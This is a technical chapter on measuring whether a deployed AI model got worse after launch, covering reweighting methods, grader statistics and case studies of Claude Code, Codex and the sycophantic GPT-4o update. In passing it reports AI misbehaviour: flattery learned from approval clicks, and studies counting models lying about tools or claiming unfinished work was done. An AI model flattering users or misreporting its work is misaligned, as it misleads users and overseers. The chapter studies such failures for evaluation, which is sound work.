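### Matching several features at once

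A launch rarely changes only one feature of the traffic. The seven fields suggested for recording traffic have only 54 categories in total, but these form 288,000 combinations, far too many to test. *Raking* adjusts the weights until the test set matches the new traffic on each field separately. For example, it requires the share of newcomers and the share of hard tasks, but not how often the two occur together.

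With two fields, each prompt's weight is the product of a factor for its task and a factor for its user:

$$w_i = a_{\text{task}(i)} \times b_{\text{user}(i)}$$

The software finds these factors by adjusting the task and user shares in turn. Suppose newcomers account for 20% of the 2,000 test prompts but 30% of the new traffic. The software first matches the tasks, using the weights of 0.67 and 4, which raises the newcomers' share from 20% to 21.7%. Raising that share to 30% then pushes the hard share slightly too high, to 40.7%, so the software adjusts the tasks again. It repeats these steps until both shares match the new traffic.

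| | Share of test | Failure rate | Share after raking | True share of new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, existing users | 72.5% | 2% | 43.6% | 45% |
| Routine, newcomers | 17.5% | 2% | 16.4% | 5% |
| Hard, existing users | 7.5% | 8% | 26.4% | 15% |
| Hard, newcomers | 2.5% | 16% | 13.6% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | 2.8% | | 5.5% | 6.4% |

Raking matches the new totals for tasks and users but puts too few newcomers among the hard tasks. It preserves the association between task and user in the test set, where newcomers' share of the hard tasks is only slightly larger than their share of all tasks. In the new traffic, newcomers bring most of the hard tasks. The error matters because the failure rate is unusually high for newcomers with hard tasks. Raking would have given the right answer if the association had stayed the same, or if being a newcomer had added the same number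 of percentage points to the failure rate on every task.

A developer who suspects that two features will change together can treat each pair of values as its own category. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did this for every pair of demographic variables when it tested weighting methods on online surveys.

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) ran that test in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, using more than 30,000 interviews with people who had volunteered for online panels. They compared the answers with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. No weighting method got the average error below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of it.

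The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics cut the average error by another 1.4 points, while the most elaborate methods beat raking by at most 0.3 points. The political variables helped most on questions they were relevant to, such as those about political engagement. The error on those questions was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weighting cut it by 2.9 points, and adding the political variables cut it by 11.7 in total. An AI developer should likewise weight by whatever predicts failure, such as the length and difficulty of a task, even if country and subscription tier are easier to record.

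Larger samples made the estimates more precise but no more accurate. With raking on all the variables, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3. AI test prompts differ from survey volunteers, but a test set can also be unrepresentative in ways that nobody recorded, and a larger one from the same source won't fix that.

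### Weights from a classifier

Some differences between old and new traffic don't fit into categories. Users may write longer requests, for example, or paste in more code. A developer can train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones and turn its answers into weights. Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's probability that conversation $x$ is new, and let $\rho$ be the share of new conversations in its training data. The weight for an old conversation is then

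$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

If the training data contain equal numbers of old and new conversations, a conversation with a 40% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.67, and one with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. These match the weights in the two-group example, because a classifier given only whether a task was routine or hard would produce these probabilities.

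The weighted average of old results equals the average for the new traffic if the model is equally likely to fail on a given conversation in both periods and every kind of new conversation also occurs among the old ones. The classifier's probabilities must also be accurate, not just correctly ordered.

The method can do well when the tasks are closely related. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted how four CodeLlama models would score on one set of coding problems by reweighting their results on others. They estimated the weights with a different kind of model, which learns how common each sort of prompt is in each set. The average error in predicted code correctness was 1.1% across nine benchmarks. But these are older models, and all the benchmarks tested coding, so the sets probably had much more in common than traffic before and after a launch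 would.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that reweighting can fail when the old and new tasks have little in common. They studied language models that grade answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct. These probabilities are often wrong, so the researchers fitted a correction on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarising. They weighted the examples from the first task with a classifier that compared the wording of the questions. The classifier usually told the two tasks apart perfectly, and the average error score was 0.362 with or without the weights.

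Kish's formula did not reveal this problem, because it gave a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, which would normally suggest that weighting had barely reduced precision. The number was high because the classifier scored all the old examples as about equally unlike the new ones, so after the researchers capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest, every example counted about the same. A high effective sample size can therefore mean either that the traffic barely changed or that it changed too much for weights to help. The developer can tell which by checking how well the classifier separates old conversations from new.

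The software did work when the old and new data overlapped. In an artificial test, weighting cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as the 0.257 with the true weights. The real samples were tiny and their tasks were very different, so most launches should be easier to reweight.

A classifier can also distinguish new conversations from old ones by features unrelated to failure, such as mentions of a news event or the new model's style in earlier replies. Old conversations without these features would get needlessly small weights. Training the classifier only on users' first messages, with dates and names removed, partly prevents this.

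Capping the largest weights, as both studies did, makes estimates more stable but moves them back towards the unadjusted figure. With a cap of 2 in the two-group example, the effective sample size rises from 1,000 to 1,600, but hard prompts then count for 25% of the total instead of 40%, and the estimated failure rate falls from 5.2% to 4.0%. A developer who uses a cap should also report the uncapped estimate.

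Simpler methods may do just as well. In Pew Research Center's tests, weights from a classifier were never more effective than raking.

### Estimating rates for sparse groups

Ten tasks in 20 countries make 200 groups, so a test of 2,000 prompts has about ten in each. One failure among four prompts gives a rate of 25%, which is mostly noise. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* deals with this by estimating all the groups together. A simple version is

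$$f_g = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\mu + a_{\text{task}(g)} + b_{\text{country}(g)}\big), \qquad a \sim N(0,\sigma_a^2), \quad b \sim N(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

where $\text{logit}^{-1}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Each task and each country has its own effect on the failure rate, and the normal distributions pull small groups' estimates towards the average. The post-stratification step is ordinary standardisation, $\hat{F} = \sum_g w_g \hat{f}_g$, with the model's estimates in place of the raw rates.

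This pull is weaker when the groups differ more. Suppose the average failure rate is 5% and the pull has the same effect as adding 40 prompts that fail at that rate to each group. The estimate for the group with one failure in four prompts then drops from 25% to 3/44, or 6.8%. The estimate for a group with 40 failures in 400 prompts drops only from 10% to 9.5%.

The statistical model can estimate a rate for coding requests from Brazil even when the test contains none, by combining its estimates for coding in other countries and for other tasks in Brazil. This works only if the effects of task and country combine in the same way for these requests as they do elsewhere. If coding requests from Brazil fail for a reason specific to them, such as a local programming tool that the AI system handles poorly, the estimate won't account for it.

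Unlike raking, the method requires the share of live use that falls into each combination of categories. Pollsters often lack such figures, but an AI company can usually count them in its own records. Mercer and colleagues didn't test the method, because it takes a separate model for each survey question, but they note that it may be the best choice when one outcome matters most. That suits a developer with a single main failure rate, but a developer tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour would need 20 models. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post replying to their study, argues that the method's real advantage is letting analysts adjust for more variables.

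### Adding cheap grades to scarce human ones

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise, and more human grading is an expensive way to recover the loss. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose an estimator called LACE that gets more out of each human grade. People grade a random part of the test set, while an automatic grader scores all of it. For new traffic, the estimate is

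$$\hat{F} = \bar{Y}_L - \hat{\beta}\,(\bar{S}_L - \bar{S}_T)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_L$ is the failure rate in the part of the test that people graded, and $\bar{S}_L$ and $\bar{S}_T$ are the automatic grader's average scores for that part and for the whole test. All three averages use the weights for the new traffic. The coefficient $\hat{\beta}$ measures how closely the automatic scores follow the human ones.

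For example, people grade 300 of 2,000 replies and find a weighted failure rate of 6%. The automatic grader flags 9% of those 300 but 8% of the full set, so the 300 probably have a higher failure rate than the full set by chance. If $\hat{\beta}$ is 0.5, the estimate falls to 5.5%.

The automatic grader doesn't have to be accurate on average. If it flags far too many replies, it inflates both of its averages, and most of the excess cancels out. With a large sample, a bad grader mainly costs the developer the gain in precision, which equals

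$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the test that people graded and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in their weighted results that the automatic scores explain.

When failures are rare, the gain from an automated grader depends almost entirely on avoiding false alarms. Suppose 1% of replies fail, people grade 15% of all replies, and every reply has equal weight. Hong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about one good reply in nine. A grader with the same error rates would explain about 2.5% of the variation in human grades, which would help only as much as collecting 2% more human grades. A grader that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000 would explain about 70% of the variation, making each human grade as useful as two and a half without the grader.

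Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight public benchmarks with three models, using correct labels for 50 to 200 of 500 questions. Its average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with the labels alone. But those tests measured how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty, without reweighting to new traffic. The version for new traffic exists only as a formula with a proof. The proof assumes that the weights are known and that results for a given kind of prompt stay the same. LACE therefore makes a reweighted estimate more precise, but it doesn't fix wrong weights or missing prompts.

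### Uses that did not exist before release

When a new model can manage a user's inbox for the first time, none of the methods can estimate how often it fails at this from tests that never included it. The developer can still work out the best and worst cases. Let $u$ be the share of new traffic with no counterpart in the tests, and let $F_S$ be the reweighted failure rate for everything else. The overall rate must then satisfy

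$$(1-u)F_S \;\le\; F \;\le\; (1-u)F_S + u$$

If 15% of conversations are of a new kind and the other 85% fail 5.2% of the time, the overall failure rate is between 4.4% (if the new conversations never fail) and 19.4% (if they always fail). Sampling error in the 5.2% estimate widens the range to between 3.0% and 20.9%.

This wide range can still inform a decision. For the overall failure rate to stay within a developer's limit of 6%, the new uses can fail no more than about 10.5% of the time. People who know the product can judge whether that is realistic. Anyone willing to assume that the new uses fail at most 20% of the time can lower the upper bound from 19.4% to 7.4%, but should state the assumption beside the result.

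To estimate $u$, the developer can apply the old-versus-new classifier to the new conversations. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new conversations, a score of 95% means that this kind of conversation is 19 times as common in the new traffic as in the old. Staff can read a sample of conversations that score above a cut-off such as 95% and decide which are new uses and which are familiar requests worded differently.

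Adding public test sets may not fill the gaps. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of adversarial prompts very unlike ordinary queries, both cover a narrow and partly overlapping range. No weighting of the two could reproduce ordinary traffic.

The bounds matter most before release and in the first hours after it. Once people start using the new feature, the developer can grade a random sample of the conversations that involve it. If 24 of 200 fail, the failure rate for new uses is 12%, give or take 4.5 points, and the overall estimate becomes 6.2%. A few hours of grading would reduce the uncertainty from new uses from a 15-point range to a margin of about 0.7 points. The existing uncertainty about familiar uses would remain.

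### Differences inside groups

Reweighting changes how much each group counts but not the failure rate within it. If hard conversations fail 15% of the time in live use, not 10% as in the test, the overall rate will be 7.2% instead of 5.2%, even if the developer measured each group's share accurately. This can happen when the test contains short coding exercises and users bring whole software projects.

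In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation of user ratings, reweighting by topic reduced the error in the estimated share of good replies from 36 percentage points to 26. The remaining error was large because, within each topic, the simulated users were more likely to rate bad replies than good ones. When the researchers made users equally likely to rate both, the error was 2.5 points for the simple average and 0.8 points after reweighting by topic.

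The error bars did not reveal the problem. In 50 repeats of the main simulation, the 95% interval from topic reweighting never contained the true figure. The researchers' software also found no topic for about half of the replies and dropped them, so even a perfect correction would have applied only to the other half.

To detect differences within groups, the developer has to grade some of the new traffic. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends this for automatic graders, with people labeling a small sample in each new setting so the developer can check whether the automatic scores are still right on average. The same approach works for a group's failure rate. If the rate for hard conversations is near 10%, grading 400 of them from the live traffic would measure it to within about 3 points, enough to distinguish it from 15%.

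A few labels from the new setting can be more useful than many from the old one. Afrin and Shihab found that their correction made the graders' probabilities worse in 34% of cases when they fitted it on the old task. Fitting the same kind of correction on 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced that share to 12%.

### Replaying old public chats

Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's recent conversations, so they have to use older public ones. In two publications, OpenAI tested how much accuracy researchers lose by doing this, using WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

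For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by a mean factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by those factors, the true rate could be about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

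In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within about 11-fold of the real rate. Their figures differ from the original paper's because they added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The old chats also triggered a failure that appeared only years later, in which GPT-5.1 misused its browser as a calculator. This happened about as often on WildChat as in actual use.

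Outsiders usually can't read a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the blog post, and from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper, where the difference could have been due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat did much worse at predicting failures connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll include six categories in this group, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. The 37 must come from a different kind of average than the usual 2.44-fold error, probably one that a few enormous misses can dominate, because the mean error for misaligned behaviour in the same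 post was only 3.6-fold and a perfect forecast has an error of onefold. The evidence that these categories were harder to predict is strong, but the size of the difference is unclear.

The likely cause is poor overlap. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Reweighting can't turn these into long tasks with tools. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in a coding product such as Codex, so WildChat might be even worse at predicting failures in coding agents.

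For ordinary chat, reweighting the conversations might reduce the error, but neither publication tried it. The researchers took random samples of WildChat and counted every conversation equally. An outsider could use raking to reweight WildChat so that its mix of subjects and countries matches OpenAI's published usage data, then check whether the forecasts improve.

### When the users change

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to study how well training on one set of users prepares a model for another. Their study, LENS, sorted English prompts by time, region and type of user, which they defined by when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. They trained 81 small models on different slices of these data. GPT-4o then chose the better answer between each model and one trained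 on prompts like those in the test. The study covered 192 combinations of training and test data.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

(A similarity of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. Pairs of samples drawn at random from all the English prompts scored 0.96 on average.)

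These are lost comparisons, not failures, since a model can lose with an acceptable answer. The losses over time may look small partly because the rival's training data covered the same earlier months as well as the later ones. The very lopsided results for user types may exaggerate the effect. Heavy users often sent nearly identical prompts from a template, so the training data for a rival trained on the same group may have included close copies of the test prompts.

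Even so, prompts from different types of user were the most similar of the three by this measure, yet models lost almost as often when the type of user changed as when the region changed. Little change in the wording of requests after a launch therefore doesn't show that the change in users is harmless. It is safer to measure failure rates separately by account age and by how heavily people use the product, and to weight by those features if the rates differ.

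LENS tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow set of prompts. Commercial assistants learn from much more varied data and may adapt better to new users. The study also changed the training data, whereas a launch changes the users of an already trained model. Its percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much a commercial model's failure rate will rise when new users arrive.

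## Deciding whether the model got worse

After the earlier steps, a developer has a complaint rate and a failure rate for each group of conversations, both before and after the launch. The failure rate comes from a graded random sample. The developer can narrow down why total complaints rose by comparing how these rates changed across the groups.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
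| Total complaints rise, but every group stays flat | The mix of users or tasks changed | Check a sample of the labels, and grade newcomers' conversations separately |
| One product, version or setting rises, and the rest stay flat | That part of the service has a fault | List what changed there, then undo each change for a random half of its users |
| Every group rises, but graded failures stay flat | Users report more, or have found a failure that the grader misses | Read a random sample of complaints, add any new kind of failure to the grader and regrade both periods |
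| Every group rises, and graded failures rise too | The model or a shared part of the product got worse, or requests got harder in every group | Have the old model answer a sample of the new requests, and grade both models' replies |

In the last case, suppose failures rose from 2% to 3%. If the old model also fails on 3% of the new requests, the requests got harder. If the old model fails on only 2% of them, the new model or something in the system around it is worse.

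Splitting the data by setting can point clearly to the source of a problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the habit to training that rewarded such metaphors in that personality, and says it developed gradually, without the drop in test scores that usually reveals a bug. But further training had also spread the habit to other settings.

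### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's public postmortem on Claude Code gives the dates and affected models for the three faults behind the complaints. The last column below is inference, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it tried these comparisons.

| Change | In force | Where it applied | Comparison that could have exposed it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at the default setting | Users on the default against users who had chosen their own setting before 4 March |
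| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Sessions with an hour's break against sessions without one |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code against Opus 4.6 through the API |

None of the changes affected the API, so API traffic could have served as a comparison group throughout. As in a staged launch, the developer should compare how much each group's failure rate changed rather than the rates themselves.

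The bug shows how much a good split can reduce the number of sessions that need grading. Suppose 5% of sessions include an hour's break, and the bug raises their failure rate from 10% to 30%. The overall rate then rises only from 10% to 11%. By the rule of thumb used for holdbacks, detecting that rise takes about 15,000 graded sessions from each period. Detecting the rise among the interrupted sessions takes about 64 from each period, which a random sample of 1,300 would contain. Thinking to split by idle time is the hard part. A developer can get ideas from its list of recent changes. In this case, Anthropic had changed how the product handled idle sessions on the day the trouble began.

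Anthropic tried to reproduce the bug and took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from staff, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, staff were also using different builds from the public.

A simple comparison of models would not have revealed the fault caused by the shorter-replies instruction. Opus 4.6 received the instruction too, so a holdback of users on that model would have had the same fault as everyone else. To catch faults like this, a holdback has to keep the old instructions and software as well as the old model.

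Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say what the 3% measures, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many extra failures occurred in live use.

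The cut in reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had detected a loss. Anthropic's internal results showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Asking a random half of users to try the new default might have changed the company's decision, even where a better test might not have.

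The dates of complaints were also a poor guide. None of the three changes was officially in effect between 10 and 16 April, yet on 14 April *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread anger about Claude's performance. People complain days after a bad session, and reporters write about it later still. A developer should therefore date each complaint by when the conversation took place.

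A change in traffic was a plausible alternative explanation for the complaints. Nolan reports that many new users arrived, first because of Claude Code's popularity and then because of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Someone who knew only that complaints and newcomers had both increased could have wrongly blamed the newcomers. Using the first row of the table requires evidence that complaint rates within groups stayed flat, not just that the number of users grew.

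Some heavy users had better evidence than a complaint count. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun editing files after reading less of the surrounding code. Comparing similar work over time removes much of the effect of new users. But Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, also replied that Laurenzo had mistaken hidden reasoning for reduced reasoning in part of the analysis.

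Other outside figures were weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These results give little sign of a decline between models. The article also cites a 47% drop in code quality measured by another security company, TrustedSec, but doesn't explain how the company calculated it.

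### Claude's server faults in 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models, which the company had dealt with the summer before. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers made the error more common, and on 31 August it affected 16% of requests.

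Such a fault barely changes the overall failure rate at first. If misrouting doubled the chance of failure from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would have risen to 5.04% in early August and 5.8% at the peak. Comparing graded failures by server type would have shown the full doubling from the first day. This is an inference, and it assumes the developer recorded which server answered each request.

Splitting the data by platform could also have helped. At its peak, the error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Customers on those services were using the same model, so a decline limited to Anthropic's own service would have pointed to the servers rather than the model.

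The other two faults began around 25 August on one of the three kinds of chip that Anthropic uses. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. Counting unexpected characters by chip type would have been an easy way to find it, and Anthropic has since added a check for them to its release process. The second fault sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A developer would have needed to run the same prompts many times on each kind of chip to see it.

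Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the finished task will pass a run in which the model made a mistake and corrected it, but a user watching that run might well complain. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. Complaints that month could also have had other causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's head of reliability as saying that capacity and reliability problems had lasted through much of July and August.

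The routing fault looks larger when measured by users affected than by requests affected. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote on its incident page for these faults, *Model output quality* (2025), that the error had degraded a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. The later postmortem found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

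### When the splits find only part of the cause

Investigating complaints doesn't always turn up a large fault. In August 2024, Anthropic told people who found Claude less helpful than before that it had found no widespread problem and had changed neither the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model nor the systems running it (Willison, 2024). That makes a general decline unlikely, but "no widespread problem" could also have described the routing error in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests.

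Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, while the company's main product figures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team investigated. They linked feedback to the exact hardware behind each reply, and trained statistical models that used features such as software version, operating system, hardware and subscription plan to predict whether users would keep using Codex.

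The splits revealed small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and tests confirmed that quality fell each time this happened. Users were also connecting more outside tools. The team concluded that there was no single large cause, and that changed use and small faults were together responsible. But OpenAI had encouraged the longer sessions by adding the summarising feature, so a developer who adjusted for session length would have hidden part of the decline that the product itself caused.

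The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure that first shipped on 1 October 2025. He reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, in January 2026. OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first faulty one, and had seen no decline. A flat result across versions therefore rules out only faults that the tests can trigger. This fault can't explain the complaints from September, since it didn't yet exist.

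### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fit none of the four patterns before its full release, because trial users rated it well. Those ratings were less trustworthy than usual. By OpenAI's account, the update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the live trial judged the result by the same kind of clicks. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

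Splitting the ratings by topic would probably not have been enough, since people seeking reassurance may have liked the flattery most. A more promising comparison would have taken requests for personal advice from both arms of the trial and used a fixed grader to count the replies that endorsed a harmful plan or an unfounded belief. Doing the same for factual questions would have shown whether the problem was concentrated in personal conversations. This is again inference, and it assumes that someone had thought to write the grader, though OpenAI had a reason to write one because some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

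A change in the task mix contributed to the mistake. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Reweighting the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend after the rollout, and by Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not describe adjusting the feedback for who was complaining or what they had asked. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, waiting for a careful adjustment would have exposed many more of them to the fault.

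### Which rate should govern a rollback

Developers can base a rollback decision on the *raw rate*, the share of all conversations that failed after launch, or on an *adjusted rate*, which removes the effect of changed traffic. Suppose a launch brings in new users. The old model failed in 2% of existing users' conversations, while the new model fails in 1.8% of existing users' conversations and 6% of newcomers'. Existing users have a million conversations a week, and newcomers have half a million.

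The raw failure rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%, while the rate adjusted to the old mix of users has fallen to 1.8%. The rise seems to favor a rollback and the fall seems to favor keeping the new model, but neither figure accounts for how often the old model would fail for the new users.

| Failures per week | New model | Old model, if it fails newcomers 7% of the time | Old model, if it fails newcomers 4% of the time |
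|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 18,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Newcomers | 30,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 48,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 |
| Overall failure rate | 3.2% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

A rollback would cause 7,000 more failures a week if the old model would fail newcomers 7% of the time, but would prevent 8,000 if it would fail them 4% of the time. The developer can estimate the old model's failure rate for newcomers by having it answer their first messages, or by including newcomers in the holdback.

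The best argument for an adjusted complaint rate is that a rollback changes the model but not the users. If the old model would have done worse with the same people, restoring it harms them. A raw rate would also penalise a team for attracting people with difficult problems, which would give it a reason to keep them out. It can also hide a real decline in the model when many easy requests lower the overall rate.

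The argument for the raw rate is that it counts everyone who was harmed. A newcomer who loses a day's work to bad code is harmed whether or not the comparison includes newcomers. Adjusting to the old mix gives no weight to the 30,000 failures among newcomers, though the company invited these users and its launch exposed them to the product. They may also be the least able to protect themselves. Nolan reports that during the Claude Code episode, Dave Kennedy, TrustedSec's chief executive, warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws in its code. Users who don't notice the flaws would rarely complain about them either.

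Adjustment also takes time and involves choices about groups, labels and weights. A company that wants to keep its model has a motive to make those choices in the model's favor. Nolan writes that Anthropic's early replies implied that users were largely to blame for the problems. A claim that the mix of users and tasks had changed would have supported that view, and outsiders could not have checked it.

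The two rates suit different decisions. A high raw rate is reason enough to act, even if the model improved, but the developer could withdraw one feature, warn new users or add human review instead of rolling the model back. To choose between the old and new models, the developer needs both models' failure rates on the new traffic. For severe failures, such as dangerous medical advice, it makes more sense to set a fixed limit on the raw rate than to require an improvement on the old model, because the old model may also have been unacceptable.

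How much evidence a rollback needs depends on its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a change made the product worse, $L$ the harm from leaving a bad change in place while investigating, and $K$ the cost of undoing a good one. Undoing the change is the better bet when

$$p > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

If leaving a bad instruction in place would do nine times as much harm as removing a good one, a 10% chance that it is bad justifies removing it. Rolling back a whole model may remove real improvements and disrupt the service. If that makes the harm of an unnecessary rollback ($K$) a third of the harm of keeping a worse model ($L$), the threshold rises to 25%. Both ratios are invented, but a team can agree on its own ratio before the launch, when no one yet knows which answer will be convenient.

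### What a report should publish

Outsiders can't check a claim about changed traffic from one adjusted percentage. A useful report would include:

- the raw and adjusted rates, for complaints and for graded failures, with the number of conversations behind each
- each group's share of traffic and its rates before and after the launch, which is enough for readers to repeat the Kitagawa decomposition
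- the weights, the population they are meant to match and the rate without them
- everything left out, such as business accounts, deliberate probing or new uses with no earlier counterpart, and how many conversations each exclusion removed
- the groups, graders and rollback limits that the team fixed before launch, with the date and any later changes
- the date of every change to the model, its instructions and its servers, with the share of users and requests affected

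Current reports contain only parts of this. Anthropic's two postmortems give dates and affected models, and the 2025 one also gives shares of requests, but neither includes complaint rates or failure rates by group. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no rates at all. Public status pages can't replace this information. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) notes that the availability figures on its status page combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' experience may differ. Availability also measures whether the service responds, so bad answers don't lower it.

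The list of changes also matters for pre-release scores. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed Claude Code's instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with older ones. A score applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and settings, so the report should state when users stopped receiving that combination.

Rules fixed in advance still need a way to handle unexpected failures. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' judgments even when live trials look good. A team could add a similar exception to its plan by naming who can stop a release and requiring a written reason. If the team starts counting a new kind of failure after launch, it should publish the results under both the original and the revised rules, so that readers can see how much the change affected the answer.
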